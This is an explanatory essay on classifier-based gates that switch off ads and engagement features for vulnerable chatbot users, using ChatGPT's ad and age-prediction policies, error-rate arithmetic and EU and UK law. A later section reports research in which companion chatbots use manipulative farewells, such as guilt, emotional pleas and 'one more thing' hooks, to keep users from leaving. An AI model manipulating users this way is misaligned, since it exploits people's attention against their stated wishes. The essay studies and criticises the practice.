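# Switching Off Commercial and Engagement Goals When a Classifier Flags a Vulnerable User

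## What it means to switch off commercial behavior for vulnerable users

Many AI products earn money from their users' attention. They carry advertisements, prompt users to buy things, or include features that increase engagement, meaning that people come back more often and stay longer. A *vulnerability state* is a lasting or temporary condition that makes a person easier to exploit or harm, such as a crisis, grief, financial hardship, emotional dependence on the product, or youth. A *vulnerability gate*, or gate, is a rule that switches off a commercial or engagement-seeking behavior (the *gated behavior*) when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, flags the user or the conversation as vulnerable. The *operator*, the company that runs the product, earns money from the gated behavior and also decides how readily the gate switches it off.

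The clearest working example is advertising in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026. Labeled ads appear below answers for people on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. More expensive plans have no ads, so switching ads off for vulnerable users affects only people on the free and Go plans.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on November 20, keep ads out of two groups of conversations. The rules on "brand-unsafe contexts" mainly protect the advertiser, which does not want its name beside a request for malware or a description of gore. The rules on "sensitive user contexts" protect the user, and they are the gate proper. They cover:

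- Unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI's examples are exclusive attachment and the displacement of human support.
- Mental and personal health. This means a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, or significant mental distress in a specific person.
- Personal vulnerability, where a real person is emotionally vulnerable or in serious instability. The examples include grief, loneliness, trouble in a relationship, coercion, unstable housing, serious illness, urgent legal jeopardy and serious financial hardship.

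OpenAI classifies a conversation by its subject, whether that subject is central, and whether someone discloses a sensitive personal situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out ads, so a user who mentions last spring's funeral while asking which desk chair to buy may still see a furniture ad. Educational or fictional framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible for ads, so a user who describes an eviction "for a short story" may see none. Both rules are flexible, and the system could not apply either with a list of forbidden words. It has to estimate what the conversation is about and whether it concerns a real person.

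The vulnerable person need not be the user. OpenAI's definition of a sensitive context includes a user asking how to look after a friend in severe mental distress. OpenAI puts suicide and self-harm crises, perhaps the clearest form of vulnerability, on its brand-unsafe list instead, with terrorism and weapons. Either list has the same effect on ads, but the placement suggests that advertisers' wish to avoid such content already gives users some protection. That protection is incomplete, because a lender might be happy to appear beside a conversation about debt. OpenAI accepts ads for personal loans and credit cards from approved advertisers in the US, and since April 2026 it has no longer blocked ads from financial advice as a category. Keeping a loan ad away from someone who is behind on the rent therefore depends on the clause on serious financial hardship and a classifier good enough to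 recognize it.

Earlier in the year, the policy used vaguer terms. In *Advertising in AI Chatbots* (2026), written for the NAI, an advertising-industry body, Jason Snyder objected that a lot depended on loosely defined phrases such as "emotionally reliant contexts". The examples in the November text partly address this objection, but words like "unhealthy" and "serious" still leave much to the judgment of the person or system applying them.

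### From signal to flag

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about losing a job, asks for help with a budget, and then mentions an eviction notice. A gate begins with *input signals*, which here are the words of the conversation. The classifier turns them into a *score* for how likely the vulnerability state is, perhaps 0.35 after the first message and 0.72 after the third. It raises a *flag* when the score passes a *threshold* that the operator set in advance, say 0.60. The flag changes the product's behavior, in this case by making the ad system leave the space below the answer empty. When the score drops or the conversation ends, the flag lapses and ads return.

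Those numbers are invented. OpenAI's policy describes the judgement in words and gives no threshold. According to the policy, automated systems do most of the ad review, people oversee and calibrate them, and the final step is a check on where the ad appears. Some classifiers produce no visible score. If the operator asks a language model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a conversation is sensitive, the wording of the instructions sets the threshold, which makes it harder to see and adjust.

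The question of when to resume commercial behavior tends to get the least attention. The placement policy has no rule for when ads resume after a user has disclosed something painful and moved on to recipes. One could read the clause on passing references as allowing ads again, since the disclosure becomes less central as the user keeps discussing recipes, or read the clause on disclosure as keeping the whole conversation free of ads.

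Every gate makes two kinds of mistake. A *miss*, or false negative, is a vulnerable user whom the classifier fails to flag. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a user whom the classifier flags but who is not vulnerable. Here is a made-up product with 10,000 users, of whom 200 are in the vulnerability state:

| | Vulnerable (200) | Not vulnerable (9,800) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged (650) | 160 hits | 490 false alarms |
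| Not flagged (9,350) | 40 misses | 9,310 correctly left alone |

The *base rate* is the share of all users who are in the vulnerability state, here 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of vulnerable users whom the classifier flags, 160 out of 200, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of other users whom it correctly leaves unflagged, 9,310 out of 9,800, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged users who really are vulnerable, 160 out of 650, which is about 25%. With $b$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity,

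$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

This classifier correctly classifies 95% of ordinary users, yet three in four of its flags are wrong. Ordinary users are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than the 160 correct flags. Lowering the threshold catches some of the 40 missed users but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Neither change affects the base rate. The same definitions apply to a gate that works on conversations, with conversations counted instead of users.

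All of these figures depend on knowing who is truly vulnerable. For age, a birth date settles the question. There is no equivalent record for loneliness or unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, so the "truth" in the table is usually a label that a human rater gave after reading a conversation, and raters disagree. The error rate of a gate based on these labels partly measures how well the classifier matches the raters.

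### What the gate switches off

In ChatGPT, the gated behavior is an ad auction. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, the system chooses ads by expected relevance and outcomes. It uses the context and intent of the current conversation, plus some signals from the user's other ChatGPT activity if personalization is on. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and can have the system aim for conversions, meaning purchases or other events they want. For click campaigns, OpenAI suggests a starting bid of three to five dollars. Eligible ads compete in a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In general, a bid in such an auction counts for more when the ad fits the conversation, and the winner pays about the minimum needed to beat the runner-up.

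OpenAI says its ad system aims to maximize value to users as well as advertisers, but an ad's relevance is a poor guide to whether it will do harm. The user with the eviction notice has just supplied the context that makes a high-interest loan relevant. A gate is a blunt remedy that removes the whole conversation from the ad auction. It doesn't change the chatbot's answer, because OpenAI runs ads on systems separate from the chat model. An operator that sells no ads has nothing of this kind to gate. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), which compares companies' official positions as of May 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude as ad-free for everyone.

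An operator can also restrict product features that don't involve advertisers. In Sora, OpenAI's video app, infinite scroll (a feed that never ends) is off by default for teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. Infinite scroll is designed to keep people watching, and OpenAI thinks teenagers need a stopping point. Operators can restrict the model's manner too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that with users under 18 the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Such conduct belongs in the same discussion as ads because a warm, clinging chatbot may well hold attention better than a polite one.

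A gate on a reward works further back. Developers train a model by adjusting it to earn more of a numerical reward, and an operator could build part of that reward out of engagement, for instance from how long people keep chatting. Let $h$ be the part of the reward for helpfulness and $e$ the part for engagement, and let $f$ be 1 when the classifier flags a conversation and 0 otherwise. The gated reward is

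$$r = h + (1-f)\,e$$

so that in flagged conversations the model earns nothing for keeping the user there. A ranking system, which orders the items in a feed, can use the same formula. OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent, so on its own account ChatGPT is no example of this design. The difference from an ad gate is considerable. Removing an ad affects one person at one moment and leaves nothing behind. A reward shapes the model itself, and a flagged user later talks to a model that learned some of its habits in conversations where engagement did pay.

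### What the classifier examines, and for how long

A classifier can judge a single message, a whole conversation or an account. Judging a single message takes little compute, but the message is easy to misread without the rest of the conversation. "I can't do this anymore" may be about a marriage or a spreadsheet. ChatGPT's ad placement rules work at the conversation level, and Microsoft says that Copilot uses the whole conversation within a session to trigger ads. It seems sensible for the classifier to examine at least as much of the conversation as the ad system does. Otherwise the ad system could use a disclosure in the first message to help select an ad in the tenth, even though the classifier never considered that disclosure.

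ChatGPT has a version of this problem across conversations. Its ad placement policy applies to individual conversations and has no provision for carrying a flag from one to the next. But when personalization is on, ad selection may draw on past chats and memory. A user could describe a bankruptcy on Monday, see no ads, and then ask about laptops on Tuesday in a new chat that isn't flagged. OpenAI may well keep Monday's disclosure out of Tuesday's ad selection, but the placement rules don't guarantee it.

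How long a flag should last depends on the user's state. Panic may pass in an hour. Grief and debt go on for months but surface in only a few conversations, so a conversation-level gate protects the user only in those few. An account-level flag would cover every conversation, but the operator would then be keeping a sensitive record that the customer is bereaved or in debt. Youth is the easy case because it lasts for years and ends on a known date.

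*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors of psychological risk factors that analyze only the AI's responses, not the user's messages, partly for privacy. The paper warns that a detection is not evidence of harm to any individual and should not be used to make judgements about specific users. The detectors can therefore monitor the model's behavior, but given this warning they are a poor basis for deciding that a particular person is vulnerable.

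### Age prediction as an account-level gate

OpenAI also restricts ads at the account level. It announced the plan in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) and began the rollout in January with *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about. The estimate can override a birth date given at sign-up, and it can change, so an account that OpenAI has treated as an adult's for some time may move into the teen version.

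When age prediction flags a user, the ads stop and the user gets the teen version, which cuts back on graphic violence, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, risky viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found in October 2026 that some advertised protections worked and others failed. Most of the flag's effects are not commercial, so a false positive from age prediction affects an adult more than one from the ad gate. The adult loses parts of the product rather than just missing an ad.

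If OpenAI lacks confidence about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 experience and leaves adults to prove their age. In effect, this gives the classifier a low threshold, since doubtful cases count as flags. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and concedes that asking adults for identification, as the company may in some cases or countries, compromises their privacy. The placement policy for sensitive conversations states no such default, only that outcomes depend on content and context.

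An adult wrongly classified as a teen can appeal through Persona, an outside identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or either one, and in Italy it may ask for both. It deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age. Appealing is optional, and a flagged adult can usually keep using the teen version indefinitely. Logged-out visitors have no account to classify, so OpenAI shows them only ads suitable for all audiences.

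The return to normal is also much better specified than it is for ads in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* promises users about a week's notice before the protections end and a reminder near the date, and any linked parent is notified too. If the system mistakenly treats a minor as an adult, the teenager has to go through verification, if the account offers it, and a parent cannot do it for them.

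Little of this would apply to grief or dependence, because a person can upload proof of age but can hardly prove that they aren't lonely. OpenAI describes no appeal for the sensitive-conversation gate, and users would probably have little reason to want one, since a false alarm does them so little harm. The remedies are instead for users whom the gate misses. They can hide or report an ad, turn off personalization, or switch to a free version without ads that allows fewer messages and lacks some tools. All of these remedies depend on the vulnerable person noticing the problem and acting on it.

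### Gates and crisis responses

Companies often describe gates, which withhold something from the party that could profit from the user's condition, together with crisis responses, which add help for the user. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* describes a crisis response that uses reasoning models for sensitive moments. These models spend longer working through the context before they answer. Another crisis response alerts a linked parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, and OpenAI has said that it may involve the police if it cannot reach a parent in a rare emergency. The break reminders in ChatGPT for Teens fall somewhere between a gate and a crisis response, since they add a message meant to cut a session short.

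An operator can set a far lower threshold for switching off ads than for starting a crisis response, because a false alarm does much less harm. Removing an ad by mistake loses the operator a few dollars at most, while mistakenly alerting a parent or sending an officer to the door can do real damage to a family. A crisis response therefore needs a threshold high enough to make such mistakes rare. An operator that already scores conversations for signs of crisis may be tempted to reuse that threshold for ads. If it does, it will keep showing ads to most of the people OpenAI's own list describes, such as the recently bereaved or tenants facing eviction, who are struggling but not in immediate danger.

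## The case for switching it off only for flagged users

Mistakenly removing an ad costs an operator little, but removing ads for everyone would take away revenue that OpenAI says helps pay for its free product. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), by the executive Fidji Simo, presents ads as a way for more people to use ChatGPT "with fewer usage limits or without having to pay". When the test began in February, OpenAI's *Тестирование рекламы в ChatGPT* (2026) ("Testing ads in ChatGPT") added that ads help fund the infrastructure that keeps the free and Go plans fast and reliable.

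Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the point more combatively in an interview about Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials. According to PPC Land, he said that more Texans use ChatGPT for free than people in the whole US use Claude. The implication is that an ad-free chatbot does little good for people who can't afford it. The comparison doesn't show that ads explain ChatGPT's wider use, since it already had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, months before its first ad. Ads also bring in little per person so far. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, although the ad business was under 200 days old. Turning ads off only in flagged conversations would keep most of this revenue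 as long as few conversations are flagged, whereas banning ads would end it.

OpenAI also has some evidence that most users don't mind the ads. In a March update to the February post, it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed ads. But these are averages, which would barely move if ads harmed one user in a hundred. Dismissals also don't capture the harm to someone who takes up a bad loan offer, since that person doesn't dismiss the ad.

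For product features and the chatbot's manner, the argument is that adults should be free to choose. Altman's September 2025 post on teen safety cites a phrase OpenAI uses internally, "Treat our adult users like adults". The post says ChatGPT doesn't flirt much by default, but should flirt with an adult who asks for it and not with a teenager. A month later Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive for everybody out of caution about mental health, which made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*). Now that the company had "new tools", it planned to relax the restrictions in most cases and allow erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that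 when critics objected, Altman compared the approach to age limits on R-rated films and said OpenAI was not the world's "elected moral police".

The argument from freedom is much weaker for ads than for flirtation. An adult who wants a flirtatious chatbot loses something when OpenAI removes flirtation for everyone, but hardly anyone misses an ad. The case for keeping ads for unflagged users therefore depends on the argument about access, which is only as strong as the link between ad revenue and what free users get.

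Both arguments assume that vulnerable users are a small minority. In January 2026, TechRadar quoted Altman's remark that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and some "may be in very fragile mental states", so OpenAI has to protect them while letting everyone else benefit. According to Platformer's summary of estimates OpenAI published the previous autumn, 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% express suicidal intent. Even with no overlap, that is about one user in 270, or about three million of the 800 million weekly users at the time.

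The vulnerable minority grows quickly as the definition widens. Mental health professionals interviewed by The New York Times thought OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, according to an extract in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because someone prone to delusions may show no signs of them in a given week. But OpenAI's list for ads includes grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship, which are surely far more common than psychosis.

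### The argument from proportion

A ban takes the behavior away from all users to protect the vulnerable minority, whereas a gate switches it off only for flagged users. Which is better depends on $V$, the behavior's value to an ordinary user, including the free access it pays for, and $H$, the net harm it does to a vulnerable user.

Take the made-up product with 10,000 users again. The gate protects 160 vulnerable users and needlessly takes the behavior away from 490 others, so it beats doing nothing if $160H > 490V$, which means that $H$ is more than about 3 times $V$. A ban would also protect the 40 vulnerable users whom the gate misses, but at the expense of the 9,310 whom the gate correctly leaves alone. The gate beats the ban if $9{,}310V > 40H$, which means that $H$ is less than about 233 times $V$. In the symbols of the earlier formula for positive predictive value, the gate beats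 both alternatives when

$$\frac{(1-c)(1-b)}{s\,b} \;<\; \frac{H}{V} \;<\; \frac{c\,(1-b)}{(1-s)\,b}$$

If an ad is worth one cent to an ordinary user, the gate is the best choice when the ad does a vulnerable user between about 3 cents and $2.33 of harm on average. For example, if one in a thousand vulnerable users who see a loan ad takes a loan that leaves them $500 worse off, the average harm is 50 cents, which is within that range. At one in a hundred, the average harm rises to $5, and the ban is the best choice.

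The argument is strongest here because the gate beats both alternatives over a 76-fold range of harm, even though three in four of this classifier's flags are wrong. A worse classifier narrows that range but doesn't eliminate it. If sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%, the lower limit rises from 3 to about 5 and the upper limit falls from 233 to about 93.

The calculation adds up small gains to thousands of people and weighs the total against large losses to a few. Someone who thinks no number of one-cent benefits can justify pushing one desperate person into debt will reject it whatever the figures are. Among everyone else, the disagreement is mostly about the size of $H$, which nobody has measured for ads in chatbots.

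An operator can also lower $H$ by banning the most dangerous ads for everyone and gating only the rest, as OpenAI does. It accepts no ads for gambling, debt settlement, credit repair or health products that prey on distress, so a vulnerable user whom the gate misses might see an ad for a personal loan but shouldn't see one for a betting site. This mixture is probably the most defensible version of the view, with the gate handling only ads that are harmless to most people but bad for some.

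### What the argument takes for granted

The operator has to be able to identify vulnerable users. In August 2025 Altman said that if a user is mentally fragile and prone to delusion, OpenAI doesn't want the AI to reinforce the delusion. PC Gamer objected that this assumes the AI can tell which users are in that state. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a similar doubt about age from the investor Mark Cuban, who wrote, "I don’t see how OpenAI can age gate successfully enough".

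OpenAI has since worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to recognize distress and emotional reliance, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* describes how the company defines a type of harm, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, and then retrains the model and changes the product. But this work concerns how ChatGPT answers. The ad policy gives no error rates for the ad gate, so outsiders can't place it in the range above.

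The replacement a flagged user gets must also be safe. This is easy with ads, because the user sees the same answer with no ad below it. But a suspected teenager gets the teen version of ChatGPT, which failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Correctly identifying a 14-year-old may do the child little good if the teen version doesn't work.

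The operator must also be willing to look for vulnerable users, although every flag costs it money. Altman said in a 2025 podcast that OpenAI resists short-term ways to boost growth, then added, "But sometimes we do get tempted" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez).

The least obvious assumption is that the operator changes nothing else when it adds the gate. If that holds, even an imperfect gate removes some harm. But Altman's October 2025 post describes a company that lifts restrictions for most people because it now has tools to deal with the risk. OpenAI makes the same connection for age prediction, which it says enables it to treat adults like adults. In the made-up product, a restriction on everyone would have covered the 40 vulnerable users whom the classifier misses. If the operator replaces that restriction with a gate, those 40 are worse off than before, though this may still be a good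 trade by the arithmetic above.

The April change that opened financial, medical and legal advice to ads was a trade of this kind. At launch, ads were not eligible to appear near health, mental health or politics. The change, which OpenAI described in its changelog as "a more precise approach", left only the exclusion of sensitive conversations to protect users seeking such advice. By the argument from proportion, this is progress, because someone comparing dental plans can see a dental ad. But the system now has to distinguish shoppers from patients, where before it only had to recognize the subject of a conversation, and someone choosing health insurance after a frightening diagnosis is both a shopper and a patient.

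In July the marketing-software company SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT. Ads appeared on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 25.94% overall, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). The article notes that these were shopping queries, not personal health conversations, so the figures can't show whether the gate failed. They do show that ads can now appear on health-related prompts.

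### What the law requires operators to detect

Several laws and regulators already treat vulnerable people differently, which gives some support to switching off commercial and engagement goals only for flagged users. They vary in how much they expect a company to find out about who is vulnerable.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it demand detection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | An AI system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, in a way that distorts behavior and is likely to cause significant harm | No, it forbids exploitation |
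| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28(2) | A platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor | No, it forbids certain ads once the platform is aware |
| California, SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or the operator knows that a user is a minor | In effect yes for suicidal thoughts, no for age |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority guidance | A customer's circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm | Partly, since staff should recognize signs of vulnerability |

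The AI Act's ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban has a high threshold, and an ill-timed furniture ad after a funeral would fall well below it. But it covers systems that distort behavior even if that isn't their objective, so an operator could break it unintentionally.

European Commission guidelines explain how this works for Article 5(1)(a), the neighboring ban on manipulative techniques, which has much the same wording on effects and harm. An important question is whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. For example, it may not be able to foresee that a user will become depressed because of events in their private life that it doesn't know about. Under the guidelines, a harm that is minor for most people may count as significant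 for children or people with disabilities. If the same reasoning applies to Article 5(1)(b), as seems likely, either adding a gate or removing the behavior for everyone would help a company show that it took precautions.

Article 5(1)(b) lists only a few vulnerabilities and does not name grief or loneliness. The legal scholars Galli and Novelli argue that the Act mostly treats vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people, and overlooks a vulnerability that is present in all interactions between humans and AI and varies with the system's design. They propose reading "specific social situation" broadly enough to include it. On that reading, the article would offer less support for switching goals off only for flagged users, because the design would need fixing rather than the treatment of a flagged minority.

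Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, comes close to requiring such a gate by law. When a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, it must stop showing that user ads based on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to evaluate a person. It can still show other ads. The article does not oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so a platform that knows little about its users will rarely have to switch off profiling-based ads. OpenAI's age prediction, by contrast, treats doubtful cases as minors. It isn't clear that Article 28 covers chatbots, since it applies to online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, and a chat with ChatGPT is private.

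For sensitive data, EU law instead has a rule that covers everyone, so no one has to decide which users are vulnerable. For instance, online platforms may not target ads by profiling people on data about their health, even with their explicit consent, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Rigid’ guidelines impact online platform advertising* explains.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to requiring a classifier. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring users who express such thoughts to crisis services, which would be hard to do without some way of recognizing those users. But the law doesn't require operators to stop advertising or selling to them. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours.

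The Financial Conduct Authority's 2021 guidance has the definition of vulnerability closest to OpenAI's. It covers poor health, life events such as bereavement or job loss, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and limited capability, such as poor numeracy. Under the guidance, financial firms should understand how common these are among their customers, train staff to recognize the signs, make it easy for customers to disclose a problem, and monitor whether vulnerable customers get worse results. They don't have to score every customer. The regulator's surveys have put roughly half of UK adults in at least one of these groups, and with a base rate that high, a gate would no longer protect a small group while changing little for everyone else. The regulator therefore expects firms to design products and communications with vulnerable customers in mind from the start, and also to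 adjust for individuals. The guidance applies to financial firms, so it would cover a UK lender that bought an ad in a chatbot, but not the company that decided whose conversation the ad appeared in.

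## The cases for protecting everyone, judging the model, or not classifying users

The case for the gate over a ban is weaker if half of users are vulnerable, a share like the one in the Financial Conduct Authority's surveys. If the share rises from 2% to 50% and the made-up classifier stays the same, the gate beats a ban only when $H$, the harm to a vulnerable user, is less than about 5 times $V$, the value to an ordinary user, instead of 233 times. If an ad is worth one cent to an ordinary user, a ban is better once the average harm passes about 5 cents. So a critic who wants to remove a behavior for everyone can argue that vulnerable people are not a small minority, or that the behavior is worth little to anybody.

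### Removing the behavior for everyone

The boldest version of the argument about numbers comes from consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive judges most practices by their effect on an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and careful, but makes an exception for identifiable groups whose infirmity, age or credulity puts them at particular risk. *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) argues that this distinction breaks down when a seller's system learns from each customer. Such a system can build a *persuasion profile*, a set of estimates of which kinds of influence work best on a particular person. One shopper may respond to scarcity and another to flattery. Someone with no illness, debt or bereavement can then become easy to exploit, because the system has learned what works on them and when to use it.

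The paper calls this *digital vulnerability*, "a universal state of defencelessness". It arises from the design of the service, the continuing relationship with the customer, and the data. On this account, a classifier that checks users for signs of weakness will miss most of the problem. ChatGPT's ad system has some of these features, since it can optimize for purchases and use data on a user's other activity, though that doesn't mean it profiles people's weaknesses.

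Defenders of gates can accept that anyone may become vulnerable and still deny that everyone is equally vulnerable. Helberger and colleagues discuss the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who writes about universal vulnerability but concedes that some people are more vulnerable than others. They also mention the legal scholar Norbert Reich, who wanted to separate vulnerability from mere weakness to keep the concept from expanding too far. The arithmetic supports Reich. If widening the definition from 2% of users to 50% only adds people whom the ad barely harms, the average harm per vulnerable user falls too. With total harm unchanged, a ban becomes about twice as easy to justify, rather than 49 times as easy.

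The same dispute exists in European policy. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European consumer organization BEUC asks lawmakers to redefine the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. The think tank CERRE sees no need for a fundamental revision in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). In *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023), the OECD accepts that most consumers may be vulnerable online, but sets out measures for specific groups as well as for everyone.

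The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, keeps a separate category of vulnerable consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would extend the category to people when a grave misfortune or circumstance has impaired their judgment. That could include a recent bereavement but probably not ordinary loneliness.

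The Commission also considered switching attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly out of concern for business models and the consumer experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. The proposal mostly requires an off switch instead. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital-rights group EDRi, notes that, of the people who told the Commission they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in.

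An opt-in is an attractive compromise because it needs no classifier, and someone who likes autoplay only has to turn it on. But a person who already depends on a feature is among the most likely to turn it on. An off switch protects that person even less, because they would have to turn the feature off themselves. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, want stronger rules that protect all users regardless of age, and would make companies prove that their designs don't exploit vulnerability. That would at least put the burden of proof on the companies, which have the data. For example, nobody outside OpenAI is well placed to measure $H$ for its ads.

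### A tactic with no value to anyone

The base rate hardly matters if the behavior doesn't benefit ordinary users either. When $V$ is zero, leaving the behavior on for unflagged users gains nothing, and a ban is better at any level of harm. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what looks like such a behavior in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. In logs from three chatbots, users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

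The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user leaves. The language model GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four rounds and then said it was leaving. The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers classified them by hand. Manipulative replies could include complaints that the user was leaving too soon, hints at something still to reveal, pleas of emotional need, or role-played attempts to grab the user by the arm.

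| App | Carried ads at the time | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The study's best-known figure, 37.4%, is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app that the researchers included as a contrast. The figures come from short test chats in which a language model played the users, so real customers may get these replies more or less often.

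In the researchers' first experiment with people, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion the team had built, said goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave at once. After the neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed 16 more seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed 98 more seconds. The other four tactics also prolonged the chat, but by less.

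People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more in reply to all five tactics. The researchers read 250 of the prolonged chats and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to go. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, and people who received it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who received a neutral goodbye.

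This suggests that $V$ is close to zero for the average user. The harm in these experiments was also small, about a minute of someone's time, and the researchers did not test adolescents or people who already depended on a companion. But a gate would be an odd remedy, because the operator would stop pressuring flagged users to stay while still pressuring everyone else.

Users' annoyance also can't be relied on to end the practice. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a farewell exchange and said how they would react. The clingy and coercive messages made them much more inclined to quit the app, but the "one more thing" message, which had prolonged chats the most, did not.

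Defenders of gates can support a ban on worthless behavior and keep gates for behavior that ordinary users value, such as flirtation with an adult who asks for it. Banning valued behavior also harms users. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions resembling grief. The most attached users presumably took it hardest.

### Ads and the incentive behind them

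Ads are a harder case because they help pay for free access. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published five days before ChatGPT's ad test began, argues for excluding them anyway. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while an ad-funded one would also have an incentive to look for a sale. A gate could handle this example by flagging the conversation, if the operator counts insomnia as sensitive.

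Anthropic also argues that even ads kept separate from the chatbot's answers reward the operator for keeping people in the product, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. This problem is harder to solve with a gate, because a flag removes an ad from one conversation and leaves the incentive in place everywhere else. Anthropic adds that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. It gives no figure, but the larger that portion is, the less ad revenue an operator would keep by choosing a strict gate over a ban.

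Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it makes money from business contracts and subscriptions. It concedes that forgoing ads involves tradeoffs and leaves itself room to revisit the choice. Forgoing ads also doesn't remove the incentive to hold people's attention, because a company that sells subscriptions wants customers to renew. In the companion study, Replika and Character.ai carried no ads but still used manipulation in more than a quarter of farewells, while Chai, which carried ads, did so less often than either. The study covered only six apps, which is too few to establish a pattern.

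Anthropic also warns that ad incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, shares this worry. She resigned on the day the ad test began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She writes that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda, and that ads drawing on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, just as Facebook's early promises of user control eroded under pressure from advertising.

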